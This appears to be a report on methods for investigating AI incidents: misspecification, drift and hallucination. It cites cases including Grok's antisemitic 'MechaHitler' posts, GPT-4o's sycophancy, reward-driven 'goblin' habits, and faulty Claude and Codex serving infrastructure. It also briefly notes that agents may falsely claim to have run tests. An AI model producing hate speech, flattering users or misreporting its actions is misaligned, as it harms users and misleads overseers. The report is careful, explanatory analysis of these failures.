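xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments and, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported, gave itself that name. The trouble followed an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that the update unexpectedly brought back "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones that the company had retired. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

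xAI noticed the bad responses on the morning of 8 July and ran what it called "multiple ablations", experiments that remove one part of a system to see what changes. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced its findings. xAI blamed three passages in the instructions:

- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its response.
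- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging and to reinforce views that users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. In particular, the instruction to match the tone of a post made Grok follow earlier posts when it should have refused. The same instruction is harmless in a friendly thread, so a release test that used only ordinary posts would have missed the problem.

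xAI's explanation has a rival. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a change that xAI made to Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend. It told the bot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That line is absent from xAI's list, although the first passage on the list is similar. The findings that Willison reproduced contain no failure rates with and without each line, so outsiders cannot compare the two explanations.

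The model itself may also have contributed. On 12 July xAI's owner, Elon Musk, wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's political extremes through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". This was a passing remark, and he reported no tests. Still, ablations on one model can show only that the behaviour depended on certain lines in that model, not that those lines would have the same effect in another. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, xAI has disclosed little about Grok's training data or alignment methods.

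### The specification-change test

To confirm misspecification, investigators have to show that the system followed its specification and that changing only the specification removes the behaviour. For a prompt, the test has four steps:

1. Check that the harmful output complies with a particular instruction.
2. Replay the recorded inputs many times with the original prompt and count the harmful outputs.
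3. Remove the suspect line, keep the model, settings and remaining context the same, and count again.
4. Put the line back and check that the behaviour returns.

If 30 of 100 replays are harmful with the line and 1 of 100 is harmful without it, the line is very likely a cause. If removing the line makes no difference, it may still matter, because two lines may each be enough to produce the behaviour on their own. Investigators should therefore also remove suspect lines together.

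Anthropic used this method in April 2026 on Claude Code, its programming agent, after users complained that its quality had declined. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate faults, one of them in the system prompt. To make a new model less wordy, Anthropic had instructed it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless a task needed more. Anthropic found no decline in several weeks of internal tests and released the prompt on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both models tested, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

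A drop of that size on one evaluation among several could be chance, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs. Finding it in two models makes chance less likely. The acceptance metric was also flawed because the original tests were too narrow to detect the harm from shorter answers. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

Changing a prompt can stop a behaviour that the prompt did not cause. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy with new instructions even though it traced the problem to training. After the July incident, xAI likewise adjusted the prompt of its newer model, Grok 4, although the problem had come from search results. Willison (2025) records in a later post that the model had no surname, so it searched the internet when users asked for one and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Investigators should therefore test a suspected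 cause by removing it, because a new instruction can mask a cause that lies elsewhere.

Testing a prompt takes hours or days because the model stays the same, but testing a training objective properly is slow and expensive because it requires retraining the model with one reward signal changed and comparing the two models. By the time the comparison is done, the behaviour may have spread into other training data.

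OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. OpenAI noticed the pattern in November 2025 but found a strong lead only after it released GPT-5.4 a few months later. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for ChatGPT, produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". It used the word roughly 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

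The Nerdy system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained part of the pattern. OpenAI then compared outputs for the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with those words higher. This kind of audit takes far fewer resources than retraining. It can show that a reward favoured a behaviour, but not how much of the behaviour the reward produced.

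The habit also grew in responses without the Nerdy prompt, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI attributes this to further training on rewarded answers that mentioned goblins, which made the model more likely to use the word everywhere. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 had the same habit, and OpenAI had to suppress it with an instruction in Codex, its programming tool. OpenAI gives no measurements from a model trained after the correction, so it hasn't shown publicly whether the correction worked.

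### Evidence of the specification

The test depends on records of what the developer wanted, what it told the system and how it approved the release.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Dated prompt versions and the differences between them | Which lines changed before the harm, and which to remove in a replay |
| Intended-behaviour document | What the developer wanted at the time |
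| Reward signals, their weights and sample scores | Whether training favoured the harmful behaviour |
| Release test results | Whether the tests covered the behaviour at all |
| Approval records and testers' comments | Which warnings the decision-makers saw, and why they went ahead |

Investigators must use the version of a specification that was in force when the harm occurred. To establish what OpenAI intended in April 2025, for example, they can use the 12 February edition of its *Model Spec* (2025) but not the 27 October edition.

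A published prompt may also differ from the text the model received. xAI had made Grok's system prompt public after an earlier incident in May, but the July update introduced retired instructions through a code change. An investigator who compared only the public versions could have blamed the line from the 4 July weekend. They would need the full context the model received for the harmful replies to check xAI's explanation.

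### Can every failure count as misspecification?

The label "misspecification" explains nothing if it covers every accident. Someone can always argue afterwards that the developer should have told the system not to do what it did, which would make a hallucination a failure to specify truthfulness and a biased decision a failure to specify fairness.

To avoid this, investigators should apply a stricter rule and call a failure misspecification only if the goal or instruction given to the system conflicts with an intention written down before the incident. The GPT-4o case qualifies, since OpenAI had written a rule against sycophancy and then trained and approved the model on signals that favoured it. The Grok case probably qualifies if xAI's change log shows that the company had retired the three instructions before July. The goblin case is doubtful, because OpenAI doesn't cite any earlier rule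 against creature metaphors.

The other two faults in Claude Code show what the rule excludes. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort to reduce delays, knowing from its tests that answers would be slightly less intelligent. Users objected, and the company reversed what it called "the wrong tradeoff". The system had done what Anthropic intended, so the fault was a decision the company later regretted. The second fault was a bug in a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for over an hour. The bug caused the feature to clear reasoning on every turn. Changing the specification would not have fixed this, because the code did not do what Anthropic intended.

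A weakness of this rule is that investigators can never find misspecification if the developer wrote nothing down. They should then report the missing specification as a separate finding rather than infer the developer's intention from the damage. Vague documents create a similar problem because almost any failure conflicts with an instruction to "be helpful".

A company can also have two conflicting intentions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure inside OpenAI by April 2025. HH succeeded by that measure and failed only by the standard of the Model Spec. Approval records are the best evidence of which standard the company applied when it released the model.

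## Drift: the inputs, the world or the model changed

A system with the right goal can work well for months and then start to fail because something has changed. To see what can change, let X be an input, Y the right answer to it and f(X) the system's answer. Leaving aside random variation between runs, the error rate is

error rate = Σ P(x) × P(Y ≠ f(x) | x)

The sum covers every possible input x. P(x) is the share of requests with that input, and the other factor is the probability that the system's answer to it is wrong. Each kind of drift changes a different part of the formula:

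- Input drift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs. An online shop's assistant may get mostly delivery questions in December and mostly returns questions in January.
- Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and right answers. If the shop shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30, the same question has a new right answer.
- System drift is a change in f, which covers the model, system prompt, retrieval store, scaffold and serving code.

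Input drift does harm only if the system handles the new mix worse than the old one. With concept drift, answers that were right when the developer tested them become wrong. System drift can break a task that has worked for years, and it can do so for every customer on the same day.

Drift often produces no error message because software reports an error only when it can't complete an operation. An assistant that quotes the old returns period has still completed every operation, from receiving the question to finding a document and writing a fluent answer.

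The same false answer can come from different kinds of drift. If the shop changed its returns rule and nobody updated the retrieval store, this is concept drift, because the world changed and the system did not. If the rule is the same but someone loaded an old document into the retrieval store, the system drifted. Investigators can distinguish the two by comparing dated snapshots of the retrieval store with the dates when each version of the rule took effect.

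### Measuring a change in the inputs

The population stability index is a common measure of input drift. An analyst sorts inputs into bins, such as types of question, and compares each bin's share in a baseline period (e) with its present share (a). The index is the sum of (a − e) · ln(a/e) over all bins. Suppose the shop's mix of questions changes as follows:

| Type of question | e | a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
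|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Returns | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product advice | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |

The index is about 0.24. It can't be negative, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign, and it is zero only if every share is unchanged. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means the distribution is stable and one above 0.25 means it has changed a lot.

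Those cut-offs can mislead when samples are small. Even if nothing has changed, two random samples of n and m requests sorted into B bins give an average index of roughly (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). With ten bins and 100 requests in each sample, that is 0.18, which an analyst could easily mistake for moderate drift. With 10,000 requests in each, it is 0.002.

An index of 0.24 from large samples shows that the inputs changed, but not that accuracy fell. Suppose the assistant answers 95 per cent of delivery questions, 90 per cent of returns questions and 80 per cent of product advice questions correctly. The new mix of questions then lowers its overall accuracy from 90.5 to 87.5 per cent. If the delivery and product advice figures are swapped, the same change in mix raises accuracy from 86 to 89 per cent. The index is 0.24 in both cases. It would be zero if the shop changed its returns rule and customers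 kept asking the same questions, even though answers based on the old rule would now be wrong.

To find out whether accuracy fell, investigators need fresh labels, which are correct answers for recent cases, established by a person or a later event. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 85 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they need nearly 700 labelled cases from each period being compared.

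*Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics* gives an example of drift that could be detected only by checking outcomes. Researchers used a model to predict COVID-19 deaths among 1,618 patients from three waves of the pandemic in Barcelona. Average predicted mortality rose from 18.1 per cent in the first wave to 23.5 per cent in the third, while observed mortality stayed near 20 per cent. Someone looking only at the predictions could have concluded that patients were getting sicker. The model's ability to rank patients by risk did not change significantly, so testing only the ranking would not have detected the problem either.

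### The sepsis model that a hospital switched off

In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used model, developed by Epic Systems, that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the failure to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use. They report that the pandemic changed the hospital's patient population, which led to spurious alerts, and altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. In this report's terms, both the inputs and the concept drifted while the model stayed the same.

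Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, measured the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared a week shortly before each system's first COVID-19 case with a week shortly after it:

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
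| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left fewer, sicker patients. That can explain the higher share, but cancellations alone would not increase the number of alerts. Wong and colleagues did not check how many alerts were correct. Finlayson and colleagues call the Michigan alerts spurious but give no count, and one of them chaired the committee that switched the model off. The published figures show that nurses received more alerts but do not establish whether the model became less accurate.

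The hospital may have been right to act whether or not the alerts were accurate. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time, and that many hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis.

The model's first version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere. In November 2022, Epic released a second version that trains on local data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The probability that it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Results varied widely between institutions, and the model still produced many false alarms. Local training can reduce the mismatch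 at launch, but the hospital's patients and practices can still change afterwards.

Most drift in hospitals is slower than the drift a pandemic causes. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, it would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in 2008–2010, a change few doctors would notice without counting the errors.

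Finlayson and colleagues list ordinary events that can cause such changes. A software update can redefine a variable that a model uses, and a merger with rural practices can bring in different patients. Statins lowered the risk of heart disease, so older models came to overestimate it. When payers reimbursed sepsis differently from other causes of death, hospitals recorded more sepsis diagnoses. An investigator should therefore look for changes in the organisation as well as in the software.

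### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Customers who use a language model over the internet may not know what the provider changed or when. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. The first edition of the study reported that GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime had fallen from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June, and many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

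Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so the apparent collapse was mostly a change in the models' usual guess. Neither version was really testing for factors. In one transcript, the March version listed the right divisors and then stated the conclusion without dividing by any of them.

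Narayanan and Kapoor's broader objection was that many readers mistook the behaviour Chen and colleagues had measured for capability. Capability is what a model can do under at least one prompt, while behaviour is what it does under a particular prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that capabilities come mainly from the long first stage of training, which developers don't repeat, whereas the cheaper fine-tuning that follows can change behaviour a great deal.

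Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 per cent in the March version to 51 per cent in the later one, a much smaller drop than before but still large. A model that always answered "prime" would score only 50 per cent on an even mix, so the March version must have done better than that. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to recognise. This may explain part of the disagreement.

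The coding results separate behaviour from capability more clearly, because the June version of GPT-4 wrote better code than the March version but followed the instruction less well. The share of programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70 per cent of the June programs passed, compared with 52 per cent of the March ones.

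For an incident investigator, the formatting change counts as system drift whether or not the model lost any ability. Software that ran GPT-4's output directly would have broken in June. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that changes in behaviour can hurt users as much as lost capability. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since, but users of newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic have reported similar declines, which both companies have investigated.

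### Daily test prompts

Operators of language models can detect system drift by running a fixed set of prompts every day. *ChatLog (2023)* was an early example. It recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks at daily and monthly intervals, to catch changes that a comparison of two versions would miss. For a deployed system, the check has five steps:

1. Choose prompts that resemble real requests and have answers a program can check. Include some that the system should refuse and some that need a tool.
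2. Run each prompt many times on the approved system to establish its normal failure rate.
3. Send the prompts every day by the same route as customers' requests, with the same system prompt, tools and settings.
4. Compare each prompt's results with its own baseline, including the format and length of the answers as well as their correctness.
5. If something changes, repeat the test to rule out chance, then look in the deployment log for changes made at that time.

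The baseline in step 2 is essential because answers vary between runs. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 changed 27 per cent of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June. When they ran each version twice, the two runs disagreed on 2.8 per cent of answers for March and 7.0 per cent for June, so random variation could not explain most of the change.

Comparing answers prompt by prompt matters because an average score can hide many individual changes. GPT-4's score on a US medical exam fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed, as it corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. An average can also hide drift that harms only one group of users.

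A fixed set of prompts can't detect input drift, because the prompts never change. It can detect concept drift only if someone keeps the expected answers up to date. Small sets also miss rare faults. With 200 prompts and a pass rate of 90 per cent, chance alone typically moves the daily result by up to two percentage points. A fault that affects 0.8 per cent of requests would show up in fewer than two of the 200 prompts on an average day.

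### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that reached users in August 2025 and made answers from its Claude models worse. All three were in the infrastructure that serves the models.

| Bug | Began | Models | Share of requests | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Fix from 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
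| Output corruption | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August (the post gives both) | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published | Rollbacks on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) |

The routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more short requests to those servers. Complaints spiked that day, but the fault was already more than three weeks old. An investigator who looked only at that day's changes would have found the traffic change that made the problem worse but missed the original routing error.

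The routing error affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of bad answers while others had none. Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds were much less exposed. The error peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

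The output corruption came from a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

The history of the compiler bug goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed.

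The workaround had been hiding a different bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations that method could return completely wrong results. The bug could also appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, so a single successful replay would have been weak evidence that the system was working correctly.

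Anthropic's evaluations missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass a test. The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic admits it relied on them too heavily. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made faulty examples harder to find. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so together they looked like random decline.

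Specific user reports helped Anthropic separate the bugs, as did the differences in the table. Stray Thai characters, for instance, occurred only on Anthropic's own service and only in certain models. For the compiler bug, engineers reduced the fault to a short piece of code that gave correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on a TPU. This is strong evidence because only the hardware and its compiler differed. The evidence about Sonnet 4 is much weaker because Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on that model. It rolled back the change as a precaution.

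None of the bugs came from the release of a new model, so a deployer that tracked only version strings would probably have seen no change. A model hash shows only which weight files are present, so a matching hash would not have revealed a routing error either. Deployers needed dates from Anthropic that they could compare with their own logs. A notice that Willison quotes gives the start and end of the Opus 4.1 problem to the minute, a period of 56.5 hours. But Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, did not list Opus 3 until 12 September, more than two weeks after the faulty code went live.

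In response, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and planned to run them continuously on the servers that customers use. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient.

### Later investigations by providers

The complaints about Claude Code came about six months later, and Anthropic's evaluations again failed to reproduce the problem at first. Of the three causes already described, the lower default reasoning effort lasted from 4 March to 7 April 2026 and overlapped with the bug that deleted old reasoning, which lasted from 26 March to 10 April. Anthropic added the word limits on 16 April, after fixing the other two. Each of the three changes affected a different part of the traffic, and Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

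This time the model and the servers were working normally. A deployer that sent test prompts straight to the model would have found nothing wrong, because the changes were in the product around it. Test prompts need to pass through every part of the system that customers use.

The deletion bug was hard to find because Anthropic's staff were not using quite the same product as its customers. An internal experiment and an unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed made the bug hard to reproduce, even when staff tested the public version. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and finding its cause took more than a week. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version, and it plans to gradually introduce changes that could reduce the model's intelligence.

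OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about its programming agent, Codex, in October 2025. The team made all employees use the same setup as customers, linked users' reports to the hardware involved, and ran evaluations on different versions and chips. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports several small causes and no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it. A bug in the way the software chose tokens made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions.

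Input drift may explain some of the complaints about Codex. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a summary, and performance falls each time this happens within a session. A growing share of sessions included these summaries, and users were also connecting more tools. An unchanged agent could therefore have done worse on average because people were giving it harder work. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many of the complaints each factor explains.

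The investigation also missed at least one fault, according to John Zachary Fitch, the developer who found it. He traced it to a security change that first reached users on 1 October 2025. On some computers, the change altered the settings that Codex passed to the programs it ran, and those programs fell back to other behaviour without an obvious error message. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, more than two months after OpenAI published its findings. OpenAI had evaluated every version since before the change, but a fault that depends on a user's setup can only show up in tests on a computer with the same setup.

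### How to confirm or exclude drift

To test for system drift, investigators replay the same recorded input on the earlier and current systems, enough times to account for random variation. If the earlier system succeeds and the current one fails, the system has drifted. They can then restore one component at a time, such as the retrieval store or the system prompt, to find which change caused the failure.

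If the system has not changed, investigators look for a change in the inputs or in the correct answers. They label samples from before and after the harm began and calculate accuracy for each type of input.

| What investigators find | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The earlier system succeeds on the recorded input and the present one fails | System drift |
| The system is unchanged and as accurate as before on each type of input, but difficult types are now more common | Input drift |
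| The system is unchanged and answers the same inputs as before, but those answers are now wrong | Concept drift |
| The earlier system also fails, and the answer would have been wrong at launch | The fault is not drift, though input drift may have exposed it |

Several kinds of drift can occur together, as they did in the sepsis case, so investigators should not stop at the first match. The tests depend on records from before the incident:

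| Record | What investigators use it for |
|---|---|
| Model hashes or version strings by date | To find out whether the model changed, and to choose the right version for replay |
| Deployment log, including routing, hardware and serving code | To list the changes that came before the harm, including those that leave the version string the same |
| Baseline distribution of inputs | To calculate the stability index |
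| Labelled samples from before and after | To find out whether accuracy fell, and on which inputs |
| Dated snapshots of the retrieval store | To separate a changed document from a changed rule |
| Results of daily test prompts | To date a change in behaviour |

The earlier system is often the hardest item to obtain. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that in 2023 OpenAI kept old versions of its models available for only a few months. A deployer can't restore a provider's old serving code at all. The best substitute is the system's past answers to daily test prompts, if the deployer has stored them. The deployer can use these to show which day the system's behaviour changed, but needs the provider's deployment log to find out why.

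## Hallucination: the output has no support

A language model can hallucinate on its first day in service, with correct instructions and no drift. Hallucinations fall into three types, and investigators check each against different evidence.

An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the supplied material. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials, although the word contains one. An investigator only has to compare the answer with the context the model was given to find such an error.

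An extrinsic hallucination is a false statement about the world, so the investigator needs an outside source to check it. Asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, the same model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

An agent can also report an action it did not take. For example, it may write "I ran the tests" when it ran none. The evidence for or against that claim is in the tool trace.

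An answer that repeats an outdated source document is not a hallucination, because the document supports it. A true statement that is missing from the source is not a hallucination either, although some summarization benchmarks count it as one.

### Refund rules, court filings and consultants' reports

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused a partial refund.

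In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It rejected what it took to be the airline's argument that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

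The Air Canada case is a well-known example of harm from a chatbot, but the evidence does not establish that the chatbot's answer was a hallucination. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many company chatbots still gave answers that staff had written in advance. An employee may have written the answer incorrectly, or the policy may have changed afterwards. The tribunal had a screenshot of the answer and part of a web page, which was enough to decide who should pay but not to determine why the chatbot was wrong.

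Court filings provide clearer cases. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by generative AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 by 23 November 2026. With a few exceptions, the database leaves out cases where AI use was only alleged, and it can't include inventions that nobody noticed.

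In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the judge and the opposing side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. An investigator who asks a model to confirm its own claim can make the same mistake, because the confirmation may also be invented.

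The number of new cases has begun to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. That is plausible, but the database counts court decisions, which lag the filings, and he may still find more cases from recent months. The totals also remain high. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* counts 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025.

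Tests of the models themselves are consistent with the quarterly figures. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* describes an analysis, first reported by *Nature*, of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newer models almost never cited academic sources that do not exist, though the analysis has not been peer reviewed. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, cautioned that invented references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

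Consultants have also published invented references. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of its fee for a report that cited nonexistent works. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) describes a similar failure at KPMG.

### Why training produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two parts, one for each main stage of training. In pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns to imitate the distribution of text in a very large collection. They show that this leads to false statements even if every sentence in the collection is true.

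Their proof starts from an easier task than writing, which is deciding whether a given statement is valid. Take a mixture that is half true statements from the training distribution and half errors picked at random. A language model can sort them by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

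error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of training text above it. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

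The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model that has not learned the date cannot tell it from the 364 wrong ones. The misclassification rate is then high and |V|/|E| is tiny, so the model must produce errors.

For such facts, Kalai and colleagues link the error rate to the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a distribution a sample has missed. If many facts appeared only once, many others probably did not appear at all. With N training examples about birthdays, the error rate is, with at least 99 per cent probability, no lower than

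singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose 20 per cent of 100 million examples are singletons and the model is perfectly calibrated. The second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so at least 18 per cent of the model's birthday statements will be wrong.

The result does not make hallucination inevitable. A program could use a database of answers and a calculator for the questions they cover, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never be wrong. But it would fail to imitate ordinary text, and pretraining rewards that imitation.

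Rare facts are only one source of error. DeepSeek-V3 probably miscounted the Ds because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. Models also copy falsehoods from their training data. The proof excludes these errors by assuming that the data are true. *Innovation* (2026) notes a related limit in the framework this theory grew from. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, so an error copied from Wikipedia does not count as a hallucination.

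### Why later training does not remove them

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models work against this effort. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

If a model has probability p of being right and an error loses k points, a guess has an expected score of p − k(1 − p), while "I don't know" scores 0.

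| Chance of being right | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost 1 point | Errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses none, a guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, so a developer who selects models by that score will favour the ones that guess. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess loses 1.8 points on average, and the model scores higher by answering that it doesn't know.

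Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. Answering then raises the expected score only if p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than t. At a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3).

Of the ten popular benchmarks examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its scoring guide, admitting ignorance might score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

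This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but weaker evidence of how many hallucinations it causes, because the researchers did not compare models trained under different scoring rules. The argument gives incident investigators a reason to look at the developer's acceptance metric. If the metric rewarded guessing and the developer had written that the model should admit uncertainty, misspecification contributed to the hallucination.

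### When a familiar name prevents a refusal

Researchers have also looked for the cause inside models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. According to the summary in *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, the model refuses by default, and "known entity" features suppress the refusal. Features are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a concept, in this case a name the model recognises.

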